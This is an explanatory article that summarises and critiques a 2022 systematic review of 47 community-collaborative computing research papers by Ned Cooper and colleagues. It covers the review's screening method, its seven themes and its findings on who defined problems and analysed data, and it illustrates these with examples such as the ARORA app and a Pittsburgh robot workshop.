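# The 2022 review of community-collaborative computing research by Ned Cooper and colleagues

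## What did the review ask, and how were its 47 papers chosen?

*A Systematic Review and Thematic Analysis of Community-Collaborative Approaches to Computing Research* is a 2022 survey of 47 papers in which computing researchers describe how they developed technology with communities. Ned Cooper, Tiffanie Horne, Gillian Hayes, Courtney Heldreth, Michal Lahav, Jess Holbrook and Lauren Wilcox wrote it. Cooper presented it that May at CHI, a leading conference in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computing technology and how to design it for them. HCI researchers had been turning from individual users towards communities for some time, but Cooper and colleagues thought the field still lacked a coherent account of what working with communities requires and produces. They found that communities often helped to design a solution but seldom defined the problem or analysed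 the data.

The review relies entirely on publications, which may record more or less than a community did in a project. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge this, and they criticize how computing research publishes and rewards community-collaborative work, not particular projects or researchers.

The review grew out of a student project. While working as a lawyer and policy officer at the Aboriginal Legal Service in Australia, Cooper read a ProPublica investigation of COMPAS, software that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. The investigation drew him towards machine learning, and he enrolled in a master's programme at the Australian National University (ANU). His final project there was with Google's People + AI Research team. According to a profile by ANU, he reviewed two decades of community-based research and proposed ways to bring its methods into the development of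 machine learning. In a 2022 interview with ANU, *Tackling the social questions in tech decisions*, Cooper said the group carried on afterwards because he had no experience of community work in computing, his colleagues at Google were starting to do more of it, and they all wanted to know how to do it responsibly and whether anything about it was specific to computing. Hayes, a professor at the University of California, Irvine, joined them. The other five co-authors worked at or for Google. The published paper covers computing in general, and it later became the first of four studies in Cooper's doctoral thesis, *Reimagining Participation in Machine Learning Research and Development* (2025).

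### Three traditions and one umbrella term

Researchers who work with communities can draw on several older traditions. Action research is done with the people concerned and aims to change their situation as well as produce knowledge. Participatory design is based on the idea that the people a system will affect should help design it. It began in Scandinavia in the 1970s, when trade unions tried to work with researchers to shape conditions inside factories, as Data & Society's *Shaping AI Systems By Shifting Power* recounts.

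Community-based participatory research (CBPR), an approach from the social and health sciences, is more demanding. *Using Community-Based Participatory Research to Develop Care Recommendations*, a 2023 paper about people aging with HIV, describes it as full and equal partnership for community members in all aspects of the research. An earlier health paper, *Community-Based Participatory Research* (2005), lists nine principles, including a partnership that shares power in every phase, a long-term commitment, and a role for all partners in making the results known. The paper presents the list as an ideal to strive for, with each partnership expected to settle on its own principles.

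These traditions overlap. A participatory design project may work with a community as a whole or with a few individual users, and papers use the labels loosely. Cooper and colleagues therefore adopted an umbrella term, community-collaborative approaches (CCA), for research in which community members take part as co-researchers throughout a project. The term refers to work with communities rather than with individuals, the focus of much of HCI, and excludes research that is only about a community or only takes place in one.

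The review's umbrella term sets a high standard, which some of the research teams never claimed to meet. In 27 of the 47 papers, researchers described their approach with terms such as participatory design, co-design or action research. In the other 20, they used terms such as community-based research or CBPR. A participatory design team that kept data analysis to itself fell short of CBPR, but it may never have promised to share that work. The review compares practice with the ideal in its umbrella term, which matters when interpreting the low numbers that follow.

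Cooper and colleagues asked what roles community members and computing researchers have in published projects, how they make decisions and share ownership of the work, and what values and outcomes drive the projects.

### From 1,397 texts to 47

Cooper and colleagues searched five databases: the digital libraries of ACM and IEEE, which are professional societies for computing and engineering, and three general academic collections, ScienceDirect, Taylor & Francis Online and Wiley Online Library. A text matched if it contained "community" together with one of "based", "led" or "driven" and one of "research", "design" or "PD" (for participatory design). It also matched if it combined "community" with terms from participatory research, participatory design or participatory action research, or if it contained the abbreviation "CBPR". For ACM and IEEE, they searched full texts or metadata. For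 the other three, which cover many fields besides computing, they searched titles, abstracts and keywords, and also required "computing", "technology" or "information system". They accepted peer-reviewed articles in English from January 1, 2000 to July 31, 2021, and the searches returned 1,397 texts.

Each of these choices left something out, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledge most of the omissions. The review lacks work in other languages and papers that describe the same kind of collaboration without the words "community" or "participatory". Its five sources don't include Springer, which publishes the journal *Computer Supported Cooperative Work*. The most consequential omission is probably the material that communities publish themselves, outside journals and conference proceedings. Cooper and colleagues left it out because they wanted to examine what scholarly publishing allows researchers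 to say about such projects. The decision is reasonable for that purpose, but it excludes the documents in which a community would be most likely to give its own version of events, so the reader learns about power mostly from the researchers' side.

To be eligible, a paper had to discuss a project that used CCA to develop a technological artifact or system. One stage of development was enough, whether design, building, testing or deployment, but general guidelines and commentary did not count. The authors excluded a paper on any of four grounds:

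- It did not discuss the development of a technology.
- No community members took part in the research.
- The researchers used technology to run the collaboration (a chat group for meetings, say) but did not intend to develop any.
- Community members helped only to evaluate the impact of a technology that already existed.

These rules are sensible for a review about building things, but they also affect which projects it includes, and that bears on its best-known finding. If researchers and residents defined a problem together and concluded that it needed a change of policy rather than a new device, a paper about their project would probably be excluded on the first ground. The corpus therefore leans towards projects in which somebody had already settled on technology as the answer, and in those projects the researchers probably had the larger part in framing the problem. Nobody can tell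 from the 47 papers alone how strong this effect is.

Screening had two stages. First, two authors read the titles and abstracts of 50 random texts and labelled each "include", "exclude" or "unclear". They report agreement of at least 0.8 (Cohen's kappa) and resolved disagreements over two texts by discussion. One author then screened the rest alone. This left 66 papers, which two authors read in full independently, then discussed, excluding another 19.

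Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. If *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which they agree and *p*꜀ the share on which they would agree by luck, given how often each uses each label, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*꜀) / (1 − *p*꜀).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. By convention 0.8 is very good, but Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* that such cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary. They also show how much the score depends on the balance of the categories. Two examiners graded the left eyes of 60 dogs as fit or unfit for breeding and agreed on 53 of them. Kappa was only 0.18, because almost all the eyes were fit and chance alone would have produced 86% agreement. When Kowalska and colleagues rearranged the figures to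 make the two grades about equally common, the same 53 agreements gave a kappa of 0.77.

Eligible papers were rare in the review's pool too. Cooper and colleagues kept 66 of 1,397 texts at this stage, a little under 5%. They do not draw the inference, but at that rate a random 50 would hold only two or three eligible papers, so the agreement score would rest on very few positive cases. The two raters mostly agreed on which texts to exclude, which is easier than agreeing on which to keep. The score also seems somewhat high for such a sample. If the raters disagreed only on the two texts and used just two labels, kappa would be about 0.65 with two papers that both kept and about 0.73 with three. It would take five to pass 0.8. The sample may have happened to include more eligible papers than expected, or some shared "unclear" labels may have raised the score. Either way, the score is weak support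 for letting one person screen the remaining 1,347 texts.

Evidence from health research suggests that having one person screen the abstracts may have caused the review to miss relevant papers. Affengruber, Dobrescu and colleagues (2022), in *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening*, cite a randomized trial in which one person reading abstracts missed 13% of the relevant studies on average, while two people missed 3%. Another review they cite found that a single screener missed a median of 5%, with a range from 0% to 58%. If 13% were missed here, the search would have
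 returned about 54 relevant papers, of which 47 were kept. The loss might be greater in computing than in medicine, because an abstract about a new app may not mention who helped to plan it, and uninformative abstracts were a recurring cause of wrongful exclusion in the studies that Affengruber and colleagues examined. In one of those studies, checking the reference lists of the included papers recovered all 11 publications that the screeners had wrongly excluded. The CCA review added no papers this way, since all 47 came through the database search.

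Seven missing papers would not overturn the main results. But when only four papers report a practice, as with shared data analysis, one or two more would noticeably change the percentage.

### From papers to themes

Cooper and colleagues recorded where and when each paper appeared, which community and other people took part, what approach the researchers said they used, what technology they worked on, and the project's outcomes and length. They interpreted the papers using reflexive thematic analysis, a qualitative method associated with the psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, in which researchers develop themes from texts and treat their own viewpoint as part of the interpretation. Two team members each read all the papers in full and labeled passages in spreadsheets with codes, short descriptions of what a passage was about, without starting from a preset list. They met repeatedly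 to compare readings, revise the codes and group them into themes, which they then discussed with the rest of the team. The team arrived at seven themes covering a project from first contact with a community to the upkeep of its results.

Cooper and colleagues deliberately reported no kappa for this part of the work. Researchers using reflexive thematic analysis do not have to reach the same codes independently, because they treat their disagreements as a source of insight. HCI researchers share no single view of what makes a literature review sound. Stefanidi and co-authors (2023) attribute this to the many disciplines the field's researchers come from, and note that it affects how people write, referee and read reviews. Cooper and colleagues used an agreement score to choose papers and open interpretation to understand them.

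The combination is defensible, but it means that the review's many percentages depend on the considered judgement of its two authors. To report that 57% of the papers describe shared control over the development of a technology, for example, they had to decide together whether what each paper described amounted to sharing control. They recorded these decisions in a spreadsheet. Differences of a few points between the percentages therefore mean little. At least one figure also contains an error. The review gives the number of projects that worked with a community in several phases as 31 papers, or 87%, but 31 of 47 is 66%.

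Since the method makes the researchers' viewpoint part of the analysis, the authors include a statement of their own position. They describe themselves as computing researchers who trained and work in predominantly Western institutions, and say they have taken part in community-collaborative projects as researchers but never as community members. They also expect Western ideas about knowledge to have shaped the corpus. The statement does not discuss employment at a technology company, although five of the seven authors worked at or for Google. MINT Lab's *Ned Cooper*, a profile by a research group he is affiliated with, records that he too was a student researcher at Google during his doctorate. By Cooper's account, his co-authors from Google were starting to do more community work at the time of his master's project. The omission should not carry too much weight, since Google openly lists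 the review among its own publications and nothing in the paper shows that the connection influenced the findings. Still, a company that builds products for a mass market has a stake in what counts as adequate participation, so a reader of a reflexive study could reasonably expect the statement to mention Google.

### What the corpus looks like

Twenty-nine of the 47 papers (62%) appeared between 2017 and 2021, even though the search stopped in the middle of 2021. This doesn't show whether community work took up a growing share of computing research, because the field as a whole was publishing more and the review gives no figure for the total. Eight of the 47 papers came from CHI, and another 15 came from three other conferences on collaborative computing, interactive systems and participatory design.

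Twenty-four papers describe projects in the United States and Canada, 13 in the Global South, six in Europe and three in Australia, and one does not give a location. The Global South group includes projects in Africa and Asia. A search in Spanish or Portuguese might well have added projects in Latin America.

Most of the communities have less social power than the researchers who approached them. Ten papers concern First Nations or other Indigenous communities, nine concern people of color in the United States, nine concern people with a disability and eight concern rural communities. Low-income, urban and residential communities have five papers each. These categories overlap considerably. Six of the eight rural papers also count as First Nations papers, and one study appears under four headings because it involved older, low-income, urban people of color. The technology tends to be modest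 in scale. Eleven papers deal with apps and five with websites. Others deal with robots, a system for monitoring air quality and a canoe that people with and without visual impairments could paddle together.

Projects also differed in length. Seventeen lasted a year or more, 20 lasted between a month and a year, and nine took less than a month; one paper does not give a length. Projects of a year or more were more common among those that researchers described as community-based (11 of 20, or 55%) than among those they described as participatory (six of 27, or about 22%). The exact percentages are not very reliable, because the groups are small and a paper may cover only one stretch of a longer relationship. But the gap is wide, and it is what one would expect if calling a project community-based signals a commitment to stay.

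Cooper told ANU that several of the questions and comments after his presentation at CHI were about how long it takes to build relationships with a community, in a field that moves quickly and has what he called "a relentless focus on publication".

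## How did researchers and communities work together?

The time that collaboration takes comes up in nearly all of the seven themes that Cooper and colleagues developed from the 47 papers. In the order of a project, the themes are:

1. Defining a community partner.
2. Building relationships.
3. Integrating community knowledge and practices.
4. Sharing control, which researchers often did when planning activities and rarely when analysing data.
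5. Working in repeated cycles and adapting the methods along the way.
6. Ensuring mutual benefits.
7. Sharing results and maintaining relationships.

The figures for each theme count what researchers reported.

### Finding a partner and earning trust

Community-collaborative approaches encourage researchers to rely on a community's own definition of itself, which may be reflected in its organizations or gathering places. In 31 of the 47 papers (66%), researchers recruited through an existing organization or representative group. A few communities approached the researchers first, and some teams advertised for participants on social media or in invite-only chat groups.

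Working through an organization gives researchers who are new to a community an introduction and somebody to vouch for them. The organization then largely decides who takes part, and the review has no figures on the people this leaves out. In 44 papers (94%), the participants included people who would use or maintain the technology. Twenty-three papers (49%) also involved others from the community, such as caregivers or staff of a local organization. Only nine (19%) involved people who would not use the technology. The designers of the canoe, for example, also worked with members of the public who would only share the space with the paddlers.

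In 34 of the 47 papers (72%), researchers described building relationships before the research activities began, while in the other 13 they first met participants during those activities. All but one of the teams went to the community's own setting for at least one stage, and 26 worked there throughout. One team held its workshops in the housing complex where its older participants lived. Another, designing voice-training software with transgender people, worked through a chat server that the community already used.

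Cooper and colleagues illustrate the effort involved with a team that they say worked for over 18 months to establish a community advisory board. *Integrating Cultural Relevance into a Behavioral mHealth Intervention for Native American Youth* (Vigil-Hayes, Futterman Collier and colleagues, 2021), the original paper, instead gives 18 months as the length of the whole study, which covered the design of ARORA, a phone app that teaches mindfulness to Hopi and Navajo teenagers. The researchers recruited the six board members in the first three months, interviewed them until month six, built and revised a prototype until month 15, and then tried it out with young people.

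Getting permission took longer than recruiting the board. The researchers had planned to work with students at a boarding school in Flagstaff, Arizona. Their university required approval from the school's board of directors, who wanted Navajo Nation to approve the research first. Navajo Nation's research review board replied that it had no jurisdiction over research outside tribal lands. After a year of looking for a way around this, the team gave up on the school and recruited young people through community organizations in Flagstaff. Vigil-Hayes and colleagues call the directors' hesitation understandable because university researchers have treated Native participants unethically in the past. The example supports the review's point about time, though much of the time was spent seeking permission rather than setting up a board.

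### Whose knowledge shapes the design

In 26 papers (55%), researchers reported trying to bring community knowledge or practices into the design process. Many of these attempts were modest. Some teams scheduled their activities alongside church services or regular meetings at a community center, and one built its project around an existing network of street outreach workers. Only a few teams reorganized the design process itself.

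According to Cooper and colleagues, one of those few teams, Sabiescu, David and colleagues (2014), let local customs and values determine who could be involved, how people made decisions and how they reached consensus. In *Emerging spaces in community-based participatory design*, the team calls this approach "designing for participation" and bases it on two community design studies. They place it in a space between the designer's view of participation and the local one, and say that these views are sometimes ambiguous and in conflict.

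Such a conflict could arise, for example, where custom lets elders speak for everyone else. Designers who follow the custom respect the community's way of deciding things but may never hear from its younger members, while insisting on hearing from each person would impose an outside idea of democracy. Sabiescu and colleagues recommend that designers examine their own practice critically and learn from other disciplines, but they offer no rule for such cases.

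The methods may rely on assumptions about how people talk to each other. Winschiers-Theophilus, Bidwell and Blake argue in *Community Consensus* that participation needs to be interpreted locally, and they point to earlier evidence that standard techniques such as brainstorming are based on Western ways of communicating. If so, holding an ordinary design workshop in a village hall does little to adapt it to the community.

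The ARORA team had no Navajo or Hopi lead researchers, so it relied on its board, which included four Navajo and two Hopi members. The board gave detailed advice that sometimes ruled out ideas. Lightning may stand for power to Hopi people, but in some contexts it is a bad omen to Navajo people. Some members thought that a coyote in the app would attract trouble. Traditional Navajo games seemed promising until the researchers, who wanted to test the app all year round, learned that people should play them only at certain times of year. They eventually settled on butterflies, which have positive meanings in both cultures, and commissioned a Hopi artist to draw one. On the board's advice, they also planned a game in which players cooperate to collect butterflies instead of competing.

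Ten young Native people in Flagstaff then tried the prototype, and several did not see their culture in it. "It doesn't seem like it's made for a specific people," one said. They wanted the app to explain what a butterfly or the color turquoise means, and a few of the younger ones also thought the butterflies should fight.

The board members were between 27 and 62 and worked or volunteered in schools, health care or community services. They knew a great deal that the researchers didn't, but their advice could not replace that of teenagers. Vigil-Hayes and colleagues reached much the same conclusion and recommended including young people directly. A count of papers that "integrated community knowledge" can't show whether teenagers were included, because ARORA would have qualified with the board's advice alone.

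### What repeated cycles cost

HCI researchers usually design in cycles. They build a rough version, show it to people, revise it and show it again. Cooper and colleagues found that almost all the projects involved the community in several phases. They think this benefits both sides, since researchers learn what is particular to the community and its members learn what the technology can and can't do.

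Most projects had several phases by either figure the review gives, but the exact number is unclear because the two figures, 31 papers and 87%, don't match. If the percentage is right, there were 41 papers, which better fits the phrase "almost all". The number 31 also appears shortly afterwards, with the correct percentage, for a different finding, so somebody may have copied it into the wrong place. The figure needs checking against the underlying data before anyone cites it.

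In 31 papers (66%), researchers described a need to change their methods during the project. Some had planned for this by setting aside stages at which the community could alter the activities or the goals. Others left room for storytelling or fitted their work around residents' daily routines. Some researchers acknowledged limits on how far they can let a community redirect the work, because they need papers and designs to secure the resources to continue.

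Each further round also takes people's time, which researchers in the corpus seldom reported on. Cooper and colleagues take this concern from *On Being Iterated* (2020), in which Dourish, Lawrence and colleagues drew on their experience with Aboriginal Australian communities to ask what iteration demands of the people involved, emotionally as well as practically. Many marginalized communities have already dealt with outsiders who visit briefly, for instance to develop a public policy, and then neglect them until the next visit. Residents may see a third workshop as more of the same, even if the researcher sees it as a refinement.

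The ARORA board's members were among the few Native professionals in their fields and already had too many demands on their time. The researchers paid them $25 an hour for design sessions but could not get them all together, so they met members one at a time over coffee or went to their workplaces. Two members, both graduate students, joined the team's weekly meetings and became the community members most consistently involved in the design process.

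This was considerate of the members' time, and it probably kept the board going. But it also meant that members rarely discussed the app with one another and learned much of what the others thought from the researchers. Vigil-Hayes and colleagues list this among the study's limitations.

### Who benefits, and when

In 29 papers (62%), researchers identified outputs for both themselves and the community. In another 11 (23%), the community received something and the researchers' only output was a publication. The remaining seven (15%) listed outputs for researchers alone, often design principles that other designers could apply but that were of no immediate use to the community.

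Cooper and colleagues counted benefits separately from outputs, since a community can receive an output, such as a website, without benefiting from it. Twenty-five papers (53%) described benefits to both individual participants and the community, 13 only to the community and seven only to individuals, while two specified neither. The most common benefit for participants and communities was "capacity building", described in 31 papers, especially a greater ability to speak up for themselves. In some projects, for example, people learned to collect and manage data and then used those skills to campaign on technology or public policy. The most common benefit for researchers, mentioned in 39 papers (83%), was a better understanding of the community and its circumstances.

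Researchers benefit from the work sooner than communities do. They can use what they hear in a first workshop immediately, while the community gets the finished technology much later, if at all. Advocacy skills become useful only when there is something to campaign about, and some community members will gain more of these skills than others.

ARORA is again an example of this delay. When the paper about it appeared in April 2021, young people had tried a version with only the mindfulness lessons, and the butterfly game was still a storyboard. In March 2026, Hagemann, Vigil-Hayes and colleagues published the results of another round of testing in *User Testing an mHealth Behavioral Health App for Hopi/Tewa Youth*. They had done the testing during the COVID-19 pandemic to guide further design, so the gap partly reflects slow publication. Even so, the researchers had published at least two papers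 about an app meant to help young people cope with stress, and both dealt with how users responded to the design. Showing that the app improves anyone's mental health would take a different kind of study.

Few researchers in the corpus described any way of measuring what communities gained, either at the end of a project or later. The counts of benefits therefore largely reflect what researchers reported that communities had gained. Measuring these gains is difficult partly because researchers and communities judge success differently. A team that worked with rural and tribal communities on internet access observed that researchers are generally measured by their productivity, while their partners may be "measured" by how stable relationships in the community become. Stability is harder to count than papers and may not be apparent until after the grant ends.

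Measurement, such as a survey every six months, would also mean more work for community members who have already given up their evenings, so researchers would have to agree with them on what is worth knowing. But without some evidence of this kind, readers can't tell whether a project built lasting skills or its participants just enjoyed a few workshops.

### After the project

In 18 papers (38%), researchers and participants presented the results together, to the rest of the community or to a wider audience. In another 18, researchers reported taking steps to share the results with participants. Eleven (23%) described no such steps, though Cooper and colleagues point out that publications alone cannot confirm that none were taken.

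One of the joint presentations took place in Lawrenceville, a neighborhood of Pittsburgh. *Toward a Public Rhetoric Through Participatory Design* (DiSalvo, Louw and colleagues, 2012) describes seven evening meetings over eight weeks at a community center. About 20 residents came to the first, and 14 stayed to the end. None claimed any technical expertise. They walked around the neighborhood measuring noise and air quality, and then designed simple robots using the Canary, a handheld device the researchers had built for the workshops, with sensors and sockets for small motors. Nearly three-quarters of the residents' ideas were about speeding or loud traffic. A resident named Mary designed a camera that would photograph any car above a certain noise level, so she could send the picture to the city. Her neighbors argued about whether this would be legal.

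For the last meeting, the researchers organized a public event loosely modelled on a science fair. Twelve participants showed their prototypes and posters to about 25 visitors, including representatives of two community organizations and a city planner. Three teams could not finish their robots to their own satisfaction. DiSalvo and colleagues regard the unfinished prototypes as an advantage because residents had to explain in other ways what they wanted and why. These explanations drew the most questions from the planner and the community leaders.

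The event let residents speak for themselves to a city employee. It met DiSalvo and colleagues' stated goal of helping people think critically about technology and use it to express local concerns. However, they do not report whether the city then did anything about the traffic, which residents who came because of the noise might have wanted to know.

In 31 papers (66%), researchers considered "in some way" whether the technology itself would last. This loose standard covers teams that trained community members to run the system, as well as teams that thought about how people would go on using it or asked who would pay for it. The ARORA researchers asked what would keep young people interested in the app. They also designed it to run on a local server in a network that a tribe owns and controls, so that it would work with a poor internet connection and any data would stay under tribal jurisdiction.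 Somebody would still have to maintain the server and pay for it.

Researchers wrote even less about what would happen to their relationship with the community after their main work ended. Good intentions may not be enough to maintain it, because community organizations change or dissolve, and researchers have to keep track of whom to contact. But papers are a poor source on whether a relationship lasted, since researchers usually write them before they know. In 2021 Vigil-Hayes and colleagues mentioned a new partnership with a Hopi-run youth organization, which came about as board members spread word of the app. The later testing with Hopi/Tewa youth suggests that the work continued, but the paper about it appeared almost five years after the review's search ended.

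## Who held power in these projects, and what did the authors propose?

In 14 of the 47 papers (30%), researchers relied on the community to identify the problem that technology should address, a decision that comes before any choices about design. In the other 33, researchers identified the problem from their own knowledge and experience, with some help from the community. Cooper and colleagues found that researchers were especially likely to do this when community members had little experience with computing.

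In 21 of those 33 projects, community members joined while the researchers were planning activities such as interviews and workshops. In the other 12, they joined only when the activities began. Together with the 14, the 21 make 35 papers, about three-quarters of the corpus, in which a community took part by the planning stage. That is a better record than 30%, but in those 21 projects someone else had still chosen the problem to study.

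The distinction between the 14 and the 33 is also unclear. Communities that started a project often already knew the researchers, or had heard from them about a problem and then looked for a research partner. In one case, a community took an interest in a subject when researchers spoke at a summit, and later invited them to plan a project. The review gives this as an example of a community-initiated project, though the researchers' talk may have influenced what the community asked for.

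Publishing habits may also hide some collaboration. Cooper and colleagues point out that a team may first publish "formative research" that hardly mentions the participants, and then a design paper that makes the problem look settled before the collaboration began. The review covered selected papers rather than whole projects, so residents may have helped define the problem in some of the 33 after all.

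Once a project had a topic, communities had much more to do:

| What researchers reported | Papers (of 47) |
|---|---|
| Community identified the problem | 14 |
| Participants helped to generate ideas | 44 |
| Shared control over planning and managing research activities | 33 |
| Participants helped to make prototypes | 26 |
| Participants critiqued prototypes or final designs | 23 |
| Shared control over developing the final technology | 27 |
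| Shared control over data analysis | 4 |

People can take part in a project's activities without sharing control over its decisions. For example, residents can spend an evening sketching ideas while the researchers decide which ones to build. Two papers describe a more ambitious arrangement called "scaffolding", in which researchers support a community in leading parts of the research.

Cooper and colleagues conclude that in most of the studies, researchers analysed the data mainly or entirely on their own. Some papers may have left out shared analysis, but researchers who described sharing control over planning and design had good reason to mention it too, since it would have strengthened their claim to be collaborating. The number of studies with shared analysis is therefore probably low.

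### Why problem definition and analysis matter so much

Action researchers argue that it is most important to involve a community in defining the problem and analysing the data. A project is more likely to address something that matters to community members if they help define the problem. If they help analyse the data, they learn to use it on their own issues instead of only supplying it to others.

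Imagine that transport researchers come to a neighborhood with an idea for an app that shows when the next bus will arrive. They hold six workshops, where residents choose the app's name and ask for large type, three languages and a text-message version for old phones. The researchers build all of it. But the last bus leaves at seven, and many residents work until nine. If the researchers had begun by asking what was wrong with the buses, residents would have said that they needed a later one. Because the researchers had already decided to build an app, residents could influence only its design, and they still have no later bus.

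The researchers then see in the usage data that hardly anyone opens the app in the evening. Any resident could tell them that people don't look up evening buses because they know there are none. Working alone, the researchers might conclude that there is little demand for evening buses.

A paper about this project would count as an example of shared control over both the research activities and the final technology, and would look like one of the more collaborative papers in the corpus. Testing the app with residents would not reveal the mistake either, because, as Cooper and colleagues note, people's criticisms of a design do not show whether it is relevant or valuable to them.

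The choice of method can also narrow the choice of problem. Pierre, Crooks and colleagues (2021), in *Getting Ourselves Together*, observe that participatory design usually ends with an artifact, product or system, while action research may also lead to a new policy or program. A team using participatory design is therefore unlikely to end up campaigning for a later bus, for example.

### Model monopoly and the burden of data work

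Cooper and colleagues link the lack of shared analysis to "model monopoly", a term from the Norwegian sociologist Stein Braten. They use it to mean that professional researchers tend to dominate discussion, particularly in traditionally scientific work such as data analysis.

Braten (1973), in *Model Monopoly and Communication*, criticized attempts to make organizations more democratic merely by giving people more opportunities to communicate. In his account, people need a model, roughly a working picture of how something behaves, to use information and to exert or resist influence. He compared a system that can simulate ideas internally and check its predictions against real results with one that has no such model and depends entirely on outside feedback. Braten expected that if the two exchanged information freely, the one with the stronger model would gain more and more control over the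 other, so open communication could preserve or even widen the gap in influence.

If Braten was right, inviting residents to a meeting about the data would not be enough. A researcher can quickly work out how an objection would affect the results, while the residents have to rely on the researcher's explanation. Braten proposed that the less influential side develop its own models independently. In the bus example, the residents already have a better model of evening travel than the researchers, and the difficulty is getting the researchers to treat it as analysis. Braten's argument is theoretical, and Cooper and colleagues observed no meetings, so their review cannot show that researchers dominated them.

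Data work can also burden the people who do it. Pierre and colleagues call this "epistemic burden" and illustrate it with two of their own earlier projects with organizations opposing police brutality. Projects that gather data about a community often rest on the assumption that its claims are legitimate only when data supports them. Community members then have to explain painful experiences again and repackage them as evidence, which takes energy they could have spent on their own work. Some may also doubt that data points can represent what happened to them, or that more data will bring any redress. Their paper, *Getting Ourselves Together*, is a self-critique based on two cases, so it shows that well-meant projects can cause this burden but not how common it is.

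Braten's argument suggests that communities need more capacity for analysis, whereas Pierre and colleagues suggest that some would be better off with less data work. The two are compatible if a community can decide whether a project needs data before anyone asks for help analysing it. That decision is part of defining the problem. Because a community could decide against using data, a higher count of papers with shared analysis would not necessarily be an improvement.

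*Moving Towards Epistemic Autonomy* (2025) takes up the concern about burden and warns that participatory methods can, at worst, marginalize people further. Cooper and colleagues also caution that participation "is not an unqualified good". Their example is assistive technology research, where some people want much greater participation by people with disabilities. Taken to an extreme, this could mean requiring every paper to have at least one author from the community concerned. Someone might then have to disclose a stigmatized condition to publish, or be included as a token author. People may also take part because they need a project's resources or feel obliged to help their community. Cooper and colleagues therefore support full participation only as far as community members find it useful, interesting and productive.

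### Why the authors criticize the system

According to Cooper and colleagues, HCI researchers favor tightly scoped projects, involve communities only in carrying them out, and lead the analysis themselves. These choices may help the researchers win funding and publish results. But researchers work within a system that rewards such choices, so Cooper and colleagues criticize that system, in which they say "we are all complicit".

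To win a grant, a research team often has to describe a problem, a method and an expected outcome. If the team needs the grant to pay for its first meetings with residents, it has to name the problem before meeting them. Publishing adds pressure when journals and conferences give more weight to the validity and reliability of results than to what community members learned. Cooper and colleagues also mention their own op-eds, blogs and workshops for parents, which the research community largely does not recognize as scholarly work.

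The explanation is plausible, but the review offers little direct evidence for it. A few papers in the corpus mention the need to produce publications and designs, but Cooper and colleagues did not interview researchers, funders or editors about their decisions. The pattern may also have arisen because some communities had no time for data analysis or no interest in it, or because some researchers did what they were trained to do. One way to test the explanation would be to compare projects that had money for a planning period with projects that did not. Cooper and colleagues call for research into these systemic issues.

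Some support comes from people on the community side. *Community Driven Approaches to Research in Technology & Society* (Venkatasubramanian, Gebru and colleagues, 2024) reports on a two-day workshop held in May 2023 for the Computing Community Consortium, a US body that helps set directions for computing research. About half of the 53 participants were computing scholars, and the rest were community members or advocates. They complained most often that academic incentives can lead researchers to exploit communities. Researchers had listed one participant's organization as a collaborator in a grant proposal without ever contacting it. Such accounts provide a perspective that the review largely lacks, though they do not show how common these practices are.

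The workshop report seems to contradict the review on one point. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues write that researchers too often ask communities only about problems and then develop solutions without enough input from them, but Cooper and colleagues found the reverse. This is probably because the review includes only papers in which community members helped to develop a technology, so it would have missed researchers who asked about a problem and then designed alone.

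### What the authors proposed

Cooper and colleagues present their proposals for structural change as questions. They ask how funding could support work with communities to define a project, instead of specifying an outcome in advance, and how publishing could encourage researchers to report on the skills that community members develop. They also want new forms of reporting that cover a whole engagement, including how the partners came to define the problem. The review's figures on problem definition and analysis justify these questions but do not show which reform would work, and the authors suggest no grant size or timetable.

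They then make four proposals about methods, the first of which is to let communities define themselves. In their view, a community depends on social relations among its members, and the differences between members matter as well as what they have in common. A researcher who selects all of an app's users over 65 has therefore found a category of people, who may never have met. Cooper told ANU that people often have more power as a group than on their own, and that this can make their relationship with researchers a little more equal. The authors want methods for identifying communities in online networks, connecting their members and helping them set up some form of representation. However, a researcher who finds a network and helps organize it will also have had a large part in defining it. The review shows that most teams worked through existing organizations, but it does not test whether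 self-defined communities have more influence.

The authors also want communities to be able to challenge HCI research and existing technologies. Researchers usually look for agreement because they need an outcome to publish, and they may leave the arguments along the way out of the paper. Cooper and colleagues draw on the philosopher Richard Rorty, who thought that science could open up conversations and keep them going even through conflict. They suggest working with communities before a project starts, to build their confidence in criticizing research, and creating forums where they can do so. This is the vaguest of the four proposals, because the authors do not say what researchers should do if a community rejects their idea. A forum would help the bus passengers only if the researchers were willing to give up the app. The evidence is also limited. The reviewed papers concentrate on building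 consensus, but if publishing leaves little room for disputes, readers cannot tell from the papers how many there were.

The proposal to build methods from community knowledge has firmer support. Many teams changed their methods during a project, but only a few reorganized the design process around local ways of doing things, and they wrote little about the difficulties. Cooper and colleagues want publications to give researchers space to explain such changes, and they want researchers to use what they learn to improve HCI's methods. Editors could provide the space fairly easily. Changing the field's standard methods would take much longer, and the review does not show that it would lead to better technology.

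The proposal on measuring and sustaining benefits is the most concrete. It lists four possible kinds of measure:

- Subjective well-being, identity and other qualitative signs of success.
- The stability of the relationship between researchers and the community.
- The stability of relationships within the community, including those between an organization and its members.
- How much the researchers' organization gains in profile or profit, compared with what the community gains.

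The last measure is a notable suggestion from a team mostly from Google, though the authors do not explain how to calculate it. They also recommend setting aside time and money to return to a community after a project, and creating publication tracks for later results. Few of the reviewed papers described any way of measuring community benefits, so such measures are needed, but further research would have to establish whether these ones are reliable.

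Finally, Cooper and colleagues ask researchers to reflect on their own position. They favor the role of a "friendly outsider", an engaged participant rather than a distant scientist. They also ask researchers to consider how their institution has treated the community in the past, and whether people trust the wider system that a project belongs to. Residents may, for example, already distrust a public service before anyone proposes an algorithm for it. The authors suggest keeping field notes on conflicts and on the work of maintaining relationships, with agreed rules for sharing the notes. A research team could do this without waiting for a funder or a journal. But it would not remove the pressures that the authors blame, because researchers who reflect honestly may still have to meet publication deadlines. The review provides no evidence on whether reflection changes how researchers share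 decisions.

### What funders could do, and what one has done

The workshop report is more specific about money. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues recommend that funders:

- Consult communities when writing calls for proposals, and include people with community expertise on review panels.
- Require or strongly encourage community members to be co-investigators.
- Give community participation and leadership a weight similar to that of traditional criteria such as intellectual merit.
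- Support projects for long enough to build relationships, and make it easy to pay community partners in a form they choose.

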